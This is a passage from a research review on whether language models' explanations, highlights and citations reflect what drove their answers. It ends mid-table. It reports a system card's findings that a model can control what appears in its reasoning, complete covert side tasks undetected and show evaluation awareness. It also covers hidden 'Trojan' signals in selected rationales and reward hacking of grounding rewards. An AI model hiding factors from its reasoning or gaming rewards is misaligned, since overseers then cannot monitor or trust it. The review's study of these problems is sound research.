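The remaining advantage doesn't require introspection either. A model that associates chest pain with heart disease will tend to give the symptom weight when deciding and to mention it when asked for a justification. The explanation would match the decision because both draw on the same associations, even if the model wrote it without access to the earlier computation. It would still be useful for prediction.

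### Quoted sentences and free text

Work on documents bears more directly on highlighted evidence. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then had to predict how each model would answer a different question about the same passage.

They compared the models' own explanations with lists of text that influenced their answers. A separate method found this text by altering the input and measuring the effect on the answer. A template then listed the text after a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

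| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence plus influential words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

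Quoting a single influential sentence helped far more than an explanation the model wrote after answering. Rewording the influential text into fluent prose removed most of the benefit, which suggests readers should see the original. But the quotation was chosen by measuring influence, so this result doesn't show that a sentence the model picked itself would help as much.

The large gains from chains of thought need careful interpretation. In one case, the predictor had to guess how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it guessed a date. With the chain of thought, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly guessed that the model would decline to answer. Any careful reader could have found that fact in the passage.

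Hong and Roth checked for this by using one model's chain to predict another model's answers. Llama's chains improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over to models that had not written the chain. The smaller remaining part seems specific to the model, as in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

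### Explanations in the form of an edit

A model can also give a counterfactual self-explanation, which shows what would have changed its answer. For example, if it labels a film review "positive", it might change "a wonderful cast" to "a wooden cast" and predict that it would label the new version "negative". The experimenters can then test this prediction by asking the model to label the edited review.

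In September 2026, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models labelled film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The main measure, the flip rate, is the share of edits that changed the model's own label. A second measure compares the edits with evidence that people had marked:

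precision = changes inside the marked evidence / all changes

If a model changes five words and four of them are in the marked evidence, its precision is 0.8.

Larger models did better on both measures. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, after accounting for the task, model family and prompt.

In one version, the model had to identify the rationale behind its label before editing those parts. Its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the human evidence, but they changed its label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt made the explanations look more human without making them better reflect the model's decisions. Asking a model to highlight evidence can therefore improve agreement with people while weakening the link to the model's behaviour.

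But the smaller edits may be part of the reason. Changing one word in a long review is less likely to flip the label than changing five, even if the model chose the word well. Ruling this out would require comparing edits of the same size with and without the rationale step.

When measuring the flip rate, failed edits are also more informative than successful ones. If a model predicts that a change will flip its label and it doesn't, the explanation was wrong. Success is easier to achieve, since a model that can write a clearly negative review will probably also label it negative, even if it relied on different words in the original.

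### How much credit an explanation deserves

Two position papers from 2026 argue for caution, for different reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is about language models that explain *human* decisions, such as why someone turned down a gamble. Wang distinguishes three achievements that researchers tend to conflate: predicting a choice, writing a plausible rationale for it, and identifying what produced it. A system that predicts well and gives a persuasive rationale has achieved only the first two.

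Wang's remedy is to state exactly what an explanation is supposed to identify, then compare the explanation with weaker alternatives, such as one from a narrator who knows only the outcome. This argument also applies quite well to models that explain themselves. The outside explainers in Mayne and colleagues' work are one such alternative, and compared with them, a model's own explanations can be credited with a few points out of more than 30.

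Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that edit-based tests suit language models, but they also give reasons to doubt the models' explanations. They argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, because it generates the explanation by the same process of prediction. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision, and models tend to produce the explanations people expect.

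The first of these arguments doesn't establish its conclusion, because a model writing an explanation can still attend to its earlier activations, so some information about the decision may be available to it. Whether the model uses that information has to be tested, and the small advantage of self-explanations doesn't settle it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people act. They suggest treating an explanation as an argument to evaluate. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Faithfulness then matters much less, because the doctor can check an argument wherever it came from. But people still need faithful explanations to audit a decision that a model has already made, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

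### What developers report

Developers have struggled to measure faithfulness in their own models. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, acknowledged that the company did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues blame existing tests, which rely on failures such as following a hint, and they expect these tests to stop working as models improve. The tests still work to some extent, because recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models switch to wrong answers when a hint points to them, although newer Claude models do so less often than older ones.

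Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no section on reasoning faithfulness in its table of contents, but it does list one on chain-of-thought controllability, or how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at this and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can keep a factor out of its reasoning, the factor's absence is weaker evidence that it had no influence, though the model may not use that ability. November's card for Mythos 5.2 appears to include the measure again, since Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) has a section on it.

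The November card also includes a measure that doesn't rely on what the model writes. An investigator examines the model's internal activations during test conversations, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly they indicate a particular state (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means the activations connect the state to a concrete choice. On this scale, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the conversations with Mythos 5.2, up from 35% with Mythos 5.1.

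Cheema objects that the card says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The score also depends on a judge's reading of the activations, which is weaker evidence of a cause than an edit that changes the choice. Still, it could support a version of the hint test without a planted hint. Researchers could take conversations where some factor appears to have shaped a choice, confirm this by suppressing the factor, and count how often the written reasoning mentions it.

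## Does asking for highlights improve answers, and does it help readers?

Asking a model to point out its evidence can change its answer. Some models got worse at questions about video and audio when asked for time spans. But *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) reports that several large models answered correctly more often when they had to highlight facts from the question. It also tests whether the highlights help people check those answers.

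### Tagging a fact in the question and again in the answer

Highlighted Chain of Thought is a prompting method in which the model first rewrites the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then writes a chain of thought that tags the same facts with the same numbers. Software turns the tags into colours, so each tagged fact in the reasoning has the same colour as its source in the question.

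One solved example in the prompt is about recycling. A family receives 50 cents for every 12 cans and 1.50 dollars for every 5 kilograms of newspapers. It has collected 144 cans and 20 kilograms of newspapers. How much money does it get?

| Tag | Marked in the rewritten question | Marked again in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every 12 cans | the 12 in 144 / 12 = 12 sets |
| 2 | 50 cents | the 50 cents in 50 cents × 12 = 6 dollars |
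| 3 | every 5 kilograms of newspapers | the 5 in 20 / 5 = 4 sets |
| 4 | 1.50 dollars | the 1.50 in 1.50 × 4 = 6 dollars |
| 5 | 144 cans | the 144 in 144 / 12 = 12 sets |
| 6 | 20 kilograms of newspapers | the 20 in 20 / 5 = 4 sets |

The answer is 12 dollars. Calculated results, such as the 4 sets of newspapers, have no tags because they don't appear in the question.

Nguyen and colleagues tagged 15 examples by hand, marking a phrase if nobody could answer the question without it. GPT-4o then imitated these to produce eight tagged examples for each set of questions. This method needs no training, unlike that of Jin and colleagues, who train models to restate facts as they reason. Because the tags mark what the question requires, even correct tags don't show that the model used the marked facts.

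### Gains on 22 sets of questions

The baseline was ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, with the same eight questions and answers as examples but without tags. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters, all from 2024.

| Type of question | Sets | Models | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Question answering and reading comprehension | 5 | 5 | 2.6 |
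| Logical reasoning | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hard or long questions | 5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Puzzles and altered maths problems | 3 | 4 | 11.4 |

The last figure is too high because the paper gives one model's baseline average as 40.5%, but the three scores behind it average 50.0%. The corrected gain is 9.0 points. The sets are also small. The percentages on one of them fit 34 questions, so a gain of 8.8 points there means three more correct answers.

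Still, highlighting seems most likely to help on these questions, because each one changes a familiar problem so that the usual solution is wrong. One puzzle involves a balance scale and 12 coins, one of them rumoured to be heavier. The model is then told that all the coins are identical and asked which one is heavier. With an ordinary chain of thought, it began the standard weighing procedure. With highlighting, it answered that none was heavier. But the method also made the model write out the sentence about identical coins just before it answered, and doing so might have been enough to produce the right answer without a tag.

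Asking for highlights brought little or no gain on some questions. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant advantage on two sets of very long questions, one about shuffled objects and one about spatial reasoning. The shuffling questions averaged 3,244 tokens, but the rewritten versions averaged 608, so most of the original text was missing. On a set of school maths problems with altered numbers, neither Llama model improved. On AQUA, the algebra questions that Lanham and colleagues also used, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3.9 points lower.

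Smaller models didn't benefit overall. Across 13 datasets, average accuracy fell by 0.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The Llama model often tagged its own calculated results, and in 16% of its responses to one set of yes/no questions, it copied solved examples from the prompt.

### How much comes from repeating the question

A model that highlights facts this way also repeats the question. To separate the effects of highlighting and repetition, Nguyen and colleagues tested partial versions of the method on six sets of questions with four Gemini and Llama models. The table shows average results across the four models.

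| What the model writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 81.5% |
| Question repeated, no tags | 83.2% |
| Question repeated, tags in the question only | 83.2% |
| Question repeated, tags in the answer only | 83.3% |
| Question repeated, tags in both | 85.6% |

They conclude that repeating the question and adding tags each improve accuracy independently. The results support a weaker claim, because every version with tags also repeats the question, and tags in only one place did no better than repetition alone. Tags in both places added 2.4 points.

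We would expect this if matching tags tied each step of the reasoning to a premise. But more than two fifths of the 2.4 points come from AQUA, where the results are erratic. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83% there with an ordinary chain, 70% when it repeated the question and 89.5% with both sets of tags. Format may explain some of this. In the main comparison, one model's ordinary chains gave no answer to 7.7% of the AQUA questions, while its highlighted chains always gave one.

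In a larger comparison, the two Gemini models answered 17 sets of questions five times. Average accuracy was 85.4% with ordinary chains of thought, 85.9% with the question repeated and 87.2% with full highlighting. The standard deviation between runs was 0.8 to 2 points, so the 0.5-point gain from repetition in particular could be noise.

Repetition can help in other settings, without any highlighting. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent seven models the whole prompt twice and told them not to reason. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated words.

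The likely reason is that the model processes the first copy of the list of names before it reads the question, so only its processing of the second copy can take the question into account.

The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 significant gains and 1 loss in 28 tests. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this because chains of thought often begin by restating part of the prompt. The benefit may also depend on the model, since *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that repeating the prompt helped a GPT model that wasn't reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku. The models in the highlighting experiments were all writing chains of thought, so a second copy of the question should help them only a little. This is consistent with the small gains from repetition alone but doesn't explain the extra gain from matching tags.

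### Misplaced tags and attention

If highlighted facts serve as premises, misplacing the tags should lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by moving the tags in the example answers to random phrases and left the tags in the example questions unchanged. Average accuracy fell by 2.1 points but remained 1.2 points above that of ordinary chains of thought.

Most of the drop came from AQUA, where accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Without AQUA, the average drop would be less than one point. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the scrambled examples made models less likely to write any tags on AQUA, and that on the other datasets the models still placed their tags sensibly. If so, the test shows that good examples matter somewhat, but not what happens when the model's own tags are wrong.

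The paper also reports that in the final layer of the two Llama models, the words of the key facts received less attention with highlighting than without it (2.3% against 2.8%), while the tags themselves received 4.5%. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the tags may store information about the words they enclose, which is possible, but they didn't test it by removing or altering the tags' activations.

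They trained small models to highlight instead of giving them examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on 3,187 highlighted chains written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fine-tuned other copies on ordinary chains. On five sets of questions unlike the training data, Qwen scored 32.9% after training on highlighted chains and 16.7% after training on ordinary ones. Llama's individual scores average 25.0% with highlighted chains and 19.2% with ordinary ones.

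They then measured the entropy of the models' attention on a set of puzzles:

entropy = −(sum over tokens of p × log p)

Here p is the share of attention that a token receives. Entropy is zero when all the attention falls on one token, and about 2.3 when it is spread evenly over ten. Training on highlighted chains lowered entropy from 2.15 to 1.77 in Qwen and from 1.67 to 1.52 in Llama, while training on ordinary chains left it about the same or raised it.

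Nguyen and colleagues interpret this fall in entropy as more attention to the tagged facts. But entropy measures only how concentrated attention is, and it would fall just as much if attention concentrated on the tags, punctuation or the wrong fact. Even attention to the right fact wouldn't show that the answer depended on it, since Basu and colleagues found attention heads that pointed to the right place in a passage while the model answered from memory.

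### Editing the rewritten question

One of the paper's failure cases comes close to a more direct test. A passage about Korean emigrants to Mexico in 1905 lists 1,003 people in total, 802 men and 231 women and children. The question asks how many more men there were than women and children, and the expected answer is 571. When Llama-3.1-70B rewrote the passage, it changed 231 to 201, and it then answered 601, which is 802 − 201.

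The original figure was still in the prompt, so the answer seems to have come from the rewritten version. But the passage's numbers don't add up, since 1,003 − 802 is 201. The model may have corrected the figure internally, and this may have shaped both the rewritten passage and the answer.

An experimenter could avoid this ambiguity by making the change. In the recycling problem, they would let the model rewrite the question, change "every 12 cans" to "every 24 cans" in the rewritten version only, and have the model continue. An answer of 9 dollars would follow the rewritten version, and 12 dollars would follow the original. They would then repeat the test with the same edit but no tags, and compare:

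effect of highlighting = share of answers that follow the edit with tags − share that follow it without tags

If models use highlighted facts as premises, they should follow the edit more often when the changed fact is tagged. The tags should make little difference if the rewritten question is just more text to condition on. The model might go back to the original question because the rewrite contradicts it, but that could happen with or without tags, so the comparison would still be fair.

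Moving the tags would avoid the contradiction. After the model tagged the question, the experimenter would move the tags to irrelevant phrases, such as "your family", without changing any words. A drop in accuracy would show that the position of the highlights matters. Nguyen and colleagues ran neither test. Elbakian and Carton found that pointing out evidence in the prompt helped GPT-4 on most of their datasets, but people had chosen that evidence, so the marks gave the model new information.

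### Checking answers with and without colour

Highlights might help readers even if they have no effect on the model. Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 university students to judge whether answers to arithmetic problems and questions about passages were right. They used 120 highlighted responses, half of them wrong. For the comparison group, they removed the highlighting tags and left the text the same, so any difference came from the colours.

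Each student saw ten responses, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each. They couldn't use scratch paper or look anything up.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per response | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct verdicts when the model was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct verdicts when the model was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

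Students with highlights were faster and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference between their acceptance rates for the two fell from 51 percentage points to 39.

One scoring rule probably exaggerates this difference. If a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues scored the student as having judged the answer wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones. The paper doesn't give the number of timeouts, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference they explain.

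Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help overall, because models are usually right. They estimate the share of correct verdicts as:

correct verdicts = a × (share correct when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (share correct when the model is wrong)

Here a is the model's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, this gives 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without. The result is higher with highlights whenever the model's accuracy is above about 75%.

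This is a poor measure of whether checking is worthwhile. With the same model, someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%, better than either group of students. People check answers mainly to find the wrong ones, and the students were worse at this with highlights.

### Why wrong answers became more convincing

The wrong answers that students accepted suggest some reasons. One was to a question about how many field goals Garrett Hartley kicked in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentions kicks of 46 and 19 yards, and later a game-ending kick of 37 yards. The model highlighted the first two and answered two. A reader who followed the highlights would have found both kicks in the passage and might not have looked for a third.

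In another, a music festival costs 420, a youth club will pay a fifth of that, and Arash has 90. The model calculated that the club would pay 84 but did not subtract it, and answered that Arash still needed 330 instead of 246. All the highlighted facts were correct. In a third, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097.

The highlights let a reader quickly check that the model copied its figures correctly, but the mistakes were in what it left out or calculated, which the method doesn't tag. After confirming several highlighted figures, a reader may feel that they have checked the whole answer. This would explain why the students were faster and more easily misled, although the study didn't record where they looked.

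Highlights didn't reliably help models check answers either. GPT-4o recognised 43% of wrong answers without highlights and 36% with them, while Llama 3.2 90B improved from 47% to 60%.

The study had no group that saw randomly placed highlights, so it can't show whether the students responded to what was highlighted or just to the presence of highlights.

### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, and others got pages it had found for other people's questions.

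The citations were all added after the answers were written, so they could not show where an answer came from. Average trust was still higher with one citation (8.10) or five (8.17) than with none (7.73).

Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their finding that trust rose even when the citations were random. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and using random ones instead of relevant ones lowered it by 0.27. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points over no citations, and the paper reports no direct test of this difference. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them under the same condition, so the uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

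Participants hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address, for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). When they did this with random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from trust in answers without citations. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives stronger evidence from a much larger experiment. A representative sample of 4,927 US adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same when the links were broken or invented.

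In a preregistered experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, but sources made them rely less on the incorrect ones. Sources may help mainly when people read them, because a source can contain something that contradicts the answer. That would explain why sources mislead people only some of the time. A highlight adds no information to the page, and the students who missed Hartley's third field goal had the whole passage in front of them.

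## Can models be built so that answers depend on the evidence shown?

The tests so far check whether a finished model's answers depend on the evidence it shows. Developers can also try to build in that dependence, either by limiting what the answering component can read or by rewarding the model during training. Limiting the input gives a real but narrow guarantee, while most rewards are based only on whether two texts agree.

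### Answering from the selection alone

A select-then-predict model has two parts. A selector reads the whole input and marks some of it, and a predictor sees only the marked text:

answer = predictor(text that the selector marked)

Lei and colleagues introduced this design in 2016 and trained both parts together, while in 2020 Jain and colleagues trained them one after the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines both versions.

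Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use one small network, BERT, for both jobs. In one of their examples, the model has to decide whether a Wikipedia article supports the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. It works as follows:

1. Split the article into sentences.
2. Pair the claim with each sentence separately, and once with no sentence at all.
3. Score the labels "supports" and "refutes" for each pair.
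4. Find the pair with the highest score. Its sentence is the rationale, and its label is the answer.

Suppose the highest-scoring sentence is "Crawford married four times." The model computes its label, "supports", from the claim and that sentence. It can learn to do this without people marking the evidence sentences. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on all the claim-sentence pairs, with more weight on higher-scoring pairs, so the network learns to give high scores to sentences that lead to the right label.

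Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call the advantage of such designs "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected text can't have contributed to the prediction. This is true of the predictor but not of the whole system, which also scored the unselected sentences when choosing what to select. Adding a sentence that flatly denied the claim might reverse the answer if it scored higher than the selected ones.

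The selected sentence may not be necessary for the answer either. If someone deleted "Crawford married four times", the model could select the next sentence, which says how her first three marriages and her last one ended, and still answer "supports". The design guarantees only that the selected text was enough for this predictor to give this answer.

The predictor can also still use parametric memory, the information stored in its weights. Glockner and colleagues included the pair with no sentence because the claim alone is sometimes enough to get the label right. A model that relies on the claim or its memory could select that pair, but it doesn't have to.

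### What the predictor loses

The table compares the accuracy of BERT reading the full text with that of Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model.

| Questions | Full text | One sentence, no human marks in training | One sentence, human marks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims) | 90.2% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 67.7% | 66.8% | 69.1% |
| Film reviews | 90.1% | 60.6% | 85.8% |

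On FEVER, where one sentence usually settles the claim, the restriction did not reduce performance. On MultiRC, people marked at least two sentences as evidence for every question, so a model that sees one sentence lacks part of that evidence. It still did almost as well as the model with the full text, so both models probably relied on shortcuts in the data. Always giving the more common label would score 57.2%. The single-sentence design at least lets a reader see that the evidence is incomplete.

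Film reviews often contain both praise and criticism, and a model that answers from one sentence can't weigh them against each other. Glockner and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for such texts, although the small training set of 1,600 reviews may also have hurt its performance.

Other select-then-predict models usually lose accuracy as well. Jacovi and Goldberg compared the error rates of these models with those of similar models that read the full text. On film reviews, the error rate rose by 20% with Jain and colleagues' method and by 160% with Lei and colleagues' (an increase of 160% would take an error rate from 10% to 26%). Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to hiding part of the input from the predictor and to the difficulty of training the selector and predictor together.

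### What the selection can give away

A selector that reads the whole text can work out an answer and pass it to the predictor through which words it highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg call one version of this a Trojan explanation. For example, the selector might highlight the beginning of a review when it classifies the review as positive and the end when it classifies it as negative. The predictor could then get the label from the position of the highlight and ignore the highlighted words.

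To test whether the positions of highlighted words could reveal a model's label, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess the label from those positions alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2% for Jain and colleagues'. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the models' own predictors used the positions. The positions might also differ simply because, for example, unhappy reviewers give their verdict later in the text.

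A selector can also predict the answer from other words in the text and then highlight a word that plausibly supports it. In an invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative and passes on only the word "disappointed". The predictor answers "negative", and the highlight looks reasonable, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg call this hidden sequence "predict-select-predict". The highlight is a post-rationalization even though the predictor saw only the highlighted word.

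Glockner and colleagues' design makes this less likely, because the network scores each sentence independently of the others. It can't base its answer on one sentence and present a different one as the evidence. A word within the selected sentence could still bias the answer.

Training can create a misleading link between the selected text and the label even if the data contains none. Liu and colleagues show a beer review from which the selector picked only a full stop. If the selector tends to include full stops for positive reviews and omit them for negative ones, the predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", which reinforces the selector's pattern. In an experiment, they trained a selector to pick 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same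 fragments.

The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks because it applies to the training reviews. The predictor did much worse on new ones, so it may mostly have memorised individual fragments. Liu and colleagues also say that they cherry-picked the full-stop example. To address the problem, they train an attacker to find fragments of each text that push the predictor towards the wrong label, and they teach the predictor to treat those fragments as uninformative. This should remove arbitrary codes, but a selector might still choose "disappointed" because of "Iran".

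Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order instead. In their "predict-select-verify" design, the model answers from the full text, a selector then looks for words that support the answer, and the system checks that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. This does not reduce accuracy, and it rules out hidden signals from the selector because the model has already answered. However, it does not show what caused the answer. The highlight is presented as a justification added afterwards, and it is guaranteed to be enough for the model to give the same answer.

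### Writing from selected quotes

Large language models can follow the same plan to write whole paragraphs. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps. The model first copies relevant spans from the documents. It then sorts them into groups, one for each sentence of the answer. Finally, it writes the answer one sentence at a time, using the next group and the sentences it has already written. Each group becomes the citation for its sentence.

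A test with Gemini compared this approach with an ordinary prompt for inline citations, which point to whole documents. On long-form questions, the best version's citations averaged 48 tokens instead of 2,153, and people needed 35 seconds to check an answer instead of 59. They judged 94.4% of its sentences fully supported, compared with 87.6% for the ordinary prompt. On summaries of several documents, however, they judged only 79.9% of its sentences fully supported, compared with 89.3% for the ordinary prompt.

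These results don't show that the selected spans were the only source, because the Gemini versions marked the spans inside the full documents, where the model could still read the surrounding text. Its sentences often included details from that text. For instance, one highlighted span mentions "the president's campaign finance report", while the sentence written from it names Obama. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were usually in the same sentence as the highlight or next to it.

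This example shows a difficulty for any design that answers from quotes alone. A quote may not identify "the president", but if the model writing the answer also receives the surrounding text, the quote is no longer the only evidence. Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a smaller model, PRIMERA, whose writing step received only the highlights. An automatic checker found support for 52.7% of its sentences on long-form questions, against 78.7% for the corresponding Gemini version. But PRIMERA has only 447 million parameters, so we can't tell from this gap how much the missing context mattered.

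A model can also fill the same gap from memory. If it receives only the quote about the president, it may still produce the name Obama from its weights, and for a well-known fact it may not need the quote at all. Hiding the rest of the documents therefore rules out other passages as the source of the answer, but not the model's memory. An experimenter could test for memory by putting a false fact in the selected quote before the writing step.

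More recent systems change this design but don't solve the problem. *XHotpotQA* (2026) uses a selector followed by a reader for questions that combine facts across languages. Its best pipeline scored 51.62 for answers but 40.49 when the supporting sentences also had to be right, though some sentences marked wrong may have been valid alternatives. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) adds a validation step between extracting evidence and listing the answers.

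*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reverses the order for questions about clinical notes. The model first drafts several answers with citations, then judges which sentences of the notes those answers relied on, and finally writes an answer with instructions to use only the essential sentences. The stated reason is that relevance is easier to judge once there is an answer. This may well find better evidence, and the final answer may depend on the selected sentences, but the drafts determined which sentences were selected.

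Other systems guarantee that quotations are real, which helps anyone checking the answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) follows each claim with a quotation and blocks any token in the quotation that would depart from the source. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also restricts the output so that extracted evidence is verbatim. But a quotation written after a claim can't have caused the model to make that claim.

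### Rewarding agreement between texts

Most current systems let the model read everything, and their developers try to improve its behaviour through training. Rewarding only correct answers isn't enough. Khan and Bhuyan tested search agents trained this way and found that they post-rationalized about as often as the model they came from. Some developers therefore reward the written reasoning too.

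Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, score three links in the work of a search agent, which alternates between thinking, searching and reading before it answers:

- whether each search follows from the thought before it;
- whether each thought uses the information the agent has just retrieved;
- whether the final thought supports the answer.

A language model checks the second link by judging whether the next thought is grounded in the retrieved passages. For the third, software usually just checks whether the answer appears in the final thought.

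Agents trained only for correct answers did well on the first link and worse on the second. On HotpotQA, 56.4% of Search-R1's thoughts passed. A version also rewarded for correct formatting passed only 24.1% of the time on Natural Questions, although it answered slightly more questions correctly than the original (48.8% against 48.0%). It often went straight from the retrieved documents to another search without commenting on them. The model may still have used those documents internally, so a low score doesn't prove it ignored them.

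Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with small additional rewards for the second and third links:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × (thoughts match evidence) + 0.02 × (answer matches thought)

The table gives averages over seven sets of questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Thoughts match evidence | Answer matches thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
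| Added reward for matching evidence | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Both added rewards | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The agents in the last two rows got the added rewards only after one full pass through the training data, and the rewards then grew gradually. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded matching evidence from the start, the rate of matching evidence rose to 76.6%, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They regard this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to encourage. The model that judged the evidence link during training also seems to have scored the results, so the agent may partly have learned to produce whatever that model rates highly.

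A post-rationalizing agent could earn both added rewards. If it can produce the answer without searching, it can still retrieve a page that agrees, restate what the page says and then answer, so that the page, the restatement and the answer all match. The rewards would catch real failures, namely an agent contradicting its sources or introducing a new answer at the end. But they only compare texts and don't test whether changing the evidence changes the answer.

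### When citations improve and answers don't

Two studies tested the effect of removing rewards for faithful citation. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical question-answering system, removing the reward raised the fabrication rate from 4.7% to 28.5%, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 75.1% to 74.8%. In *RSAT* (2026), small models answer questions about tables and cite the cells they used. Without the faithfulness reward, a Qwen model's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117 and its citations became "essentially *random*", while its answer score rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.635.

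Both papers show that good citations need their own reward. But if a model can answer just as well with random citations, as the stable accuracy suggests, its answers don't depend on the citations being correct. The reward may have taught the model to find better support for answers it would have reached anyway.

*GRACE* (2026) rewards a model for declaring its source. Before answering, the model must either quote supporting sentences or state that the evidence is insufficient and that it is relying on its own knowledge. This warns readers when the documents lack the answer. But when the documents contain the answer, the model earns the reward by quoting the right sentence, even if it answered from memory.

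### Copying for credit

Rewards for agreement can also make answers worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so the reward depends on how much the model copies:

reward = own + copied share × (copied − own)

Here "own" is the share of the model's own sentences that have support, and "copied" is the share of its copied sentences that do. If these are 80% and 95%, a model that copies 40% of its sentences scores 86%. Copying 70% would raise the score to 90.5% without making the model's own sentences any more reliable.

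The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on a set of long-form questions. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appeared in its responses.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Average length | Refused | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
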